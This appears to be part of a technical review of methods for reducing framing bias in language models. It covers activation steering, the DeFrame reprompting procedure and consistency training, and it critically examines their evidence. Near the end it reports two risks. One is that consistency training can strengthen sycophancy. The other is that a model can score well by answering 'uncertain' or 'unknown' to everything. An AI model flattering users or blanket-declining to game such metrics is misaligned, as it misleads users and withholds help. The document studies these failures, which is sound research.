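There is evidence that fine-tuning can make models sensitive to presentation. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) describes models deliberately tuned to respond to features such as an emotional or authoritative tone. In some of them, the tuning changed which false claims the model accepted, while overall accuracy and confidence stayed the same. Later training also changed how the paired open models chose between gambles. The effect of gain–loss wording still needs to be tested in a swap experiment like that of Itzhak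 and colleagues that includes preference training and uses matched versions with equal odds.

### Subtracting a bias from the model's activations

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations, which the next layer uses. If a bias corresponds to a recognisable pattern in the activations, developers might be able to remove it without retraining the model. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tried this with Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, for four families of bias:

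1. They wrote pairs of prompts with the same task but different guidance. In one pair, the first prompt stated that similar past cases often predict future performance reliably, and the second stated that they do not.
2. They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, in all 80 layers.
3. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the activations which version the model had read. It was right 97.8% of the time on average.
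4. They subtracted the average activations for the second version from those for the first. The result is a direction, v, that should represent the bias.
5. While the model answered new questions, they replaced its activations h with h − αv, where α sets the strength of the change. Researchers call this steering.

The probe's accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems. In a first attempt, only one prompt in each pair contained guidance, and the probe was almost perfect even in the earliest layer, where a model has barely begun to process meaning. Huang and colleagues rightly concluded that it was detecting whether the prompt contained guidance. Both prompts in the new pairs contain guidance, but the sentences differ, and the probe was still almost perfect in most layers for three of the four model families. It may have learned to recognise the sentence rather than a bias, because its training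 labels recorded which prompt the model had read, not whether the model's answer was biased.

Steering reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%, but this took steering strengths (α) of 1.6 to 3.0. The reported drop in Llama's abilities was less than one percentage point, averaged over 25 tests in areas such as medical questions and reasoning. The researchers measured that drop at α = 0.1, where biased answers fell by only 5% to 9%.

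Qwen performed much worse at higher steering strengths. Steering against judgement biases at α = 2.2 lowered its average score by 19 points and its score on medical exam questions by 50.5 points. The best reported reduction in those biases came at an even higher strength, α = 3.0.

A control experiment in which Huang and colleagues steered the models in 100 random directions raises a more serious doubt. The learned direction did not reduce bias significantly more than the random ones in any of the eight combinations of model and bias family, and in three it reduced bias slightly less. The researchers still see a small average advantage for the learned directions, but the simplest explanation is that any large enough disturbance lowers the bias score.

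The objection about consistency applies to steering. In preliminary runs, strong steering eliminated every biased answer, but at α = 1 and above, accuracy also fell to zero on ten easy questions, such as the capital of France. A count of biased answers can reach zero because the model no longer gives usable answers.

*CogBias* is only partly about framing, one of 30 biases in its judgement family. Its most specific result on framing comes from prompts rather than steering. When given debiasing instructions, the models matched their control answers on 24.3% of framing questions, up from 17.7%, but they matched them less often across the judgement biases as a whole.

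Hwang and colleagues looked for the effect of framing inside three small models by comparing activations on stories where the frame changed the decision with activations on stories where it didn't. The activations diverged mainly in the later layers, close to the final choice. On their benchmark, existing remedies based on prompts and steering made models more sensitive to framing. Their own method, VALIGN, reduced the number of changed decisions by steering activations towards a stable set of values and removing directions associated with time and vividness. The number of changed decisions is an imperfect measure, though, because a model tied firmly to one value could decide consistently and still ignore facts that ought to matter.

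### Having the model consider the opposite frame

A developer who can't alter a model's activations can prompt the model to reframe the question. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) presents such a procedure for questions about social stereotypes. In one example, everyone has left a party except Barbara and Richard. One version of the question is who was acting calmly and reasonably, and the other is who was acting irrationally. The text doesn't contain the answer to either, so the correct response to both is "undetermined". A small Qwen model answered "Richard" to the first and "undetermined" to the second.

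DeFrame has four steps, each of which requires a separate call to the model:

1. The model answers the original question.
2. It rewrites the question in the opposite frame, here by asking who was irrational instead of who was calm.
3. It reads both questions and writes a short guideline for answering them fairly and consistently.
4. It checks its first answer against the guideline and revises the answer if necessary.

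Lim and colleagues tested eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On BBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes, DeFrame reduced the average bias score by 93% and the difference in bias between positive and negative frames by 92%.

These figures can't rule out that the model simply declines more often. The researchers used only BBQ questions that lack the information needed to answer them, so "unknown" was always correct. They counted refusals as "unknown", and the prompt in step 3 names "cannot determine" as the safe answer when evidence is insufficient. A model that replied "unknown" to every question would have scored perfectly. BBQ also contains questions whose text reveals the answer, and testing on those would show whether the model still answers when it should.

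Another of their benchmarks requires a "yes" or "no" answer to questions such as whether a patient should have priority for a kidney transplant. On this benchmark, the frame changed how models treated women compared with men. DeFrame reduced the average size of that difference by 55%, but nearly all of the improvement came from one model, Qwen2.5-7B. Without it, the reduction is 12%, and the difference grew in three of the eight models. The procedure seems to help much less when a model can't answer "unknown".

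The opposite frame may not be the main reason the procedure works either. On questions about disability, just asking Llama 3.1 8B to check its first answer for bias reduced the difference between frames from 12.3 points to 2.1, and the full procedure reduced it to 0.2. On questions about gender, the full procedure reduced the difference only from 3.9 points to 2.5.

### Training models to answer consistently

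Developers can also train consistency directly. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) put each question to a model in several wordings, took its most common answer, and trained it to give that answer to all of them. A second part of the training moved the model's internal representations of the minority and less confident cases closer to those of the confident majority. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers. On 11 datasets with 4 to 15 wordings per question, they trained on some wordings, tested on others, and found that agreement and performance both improved.

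Majority training can improve accuracy because a model may get one wording of a question wrong even when it gets most others right. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models frequently answer either a question or its paraphrase correctly, but not both. If a model is right on six of ten wordings, majority training can make it perfectly consistent and right on all ten. But if it gives the same wrong answer to six of the ten, the training can make it just as consistent and wrong on all of them.

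Framing adds a further problem, because the majority answer depends on which wordings the developer includes. Suppose a model always chooses the sure option under gain wording and the gamble under loss wording. Training it on the majority answer from seven gain versions and three loss versions would teach it to take the sure option, and the reverse mix would teach it to gamble. With equal numbers there is no majority. Training on either uneven mix would make the model consistent, but the developer would have set its attitude to risk by accident.

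*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general form for such training. A function φ gives a pair of answers 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not. The developer trains the model to maximise L + λφ, where L measures how well the model does on ordinary training examples and λ sets how much consistency counts.

L matters because a model can get the best possible φ by answering "uncertain" to every question. Pres and colleagues warn that training on consistency alone could produce overly cautious models. They recommend combining consistency training with rewards for helpful and specific answers, or limiting how far the model can move from its earlier behaviour. They also cite Africa and Mani, who found that consistency training can strengthen sycophancy in models built to study sycophancy.

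The same framework can also require answers to change. A developer could reward a model for giving the same advice when a 60% chance of success is reworded as a 40% chance of failure, and different advice when the chance of success falls from 80% to 20%. A model that always answered "uncertain" would lose points. But a model that recommended actions likely to fail and rejected those likely to succeed would still pass both checks, so training also needs some questions with known answers.
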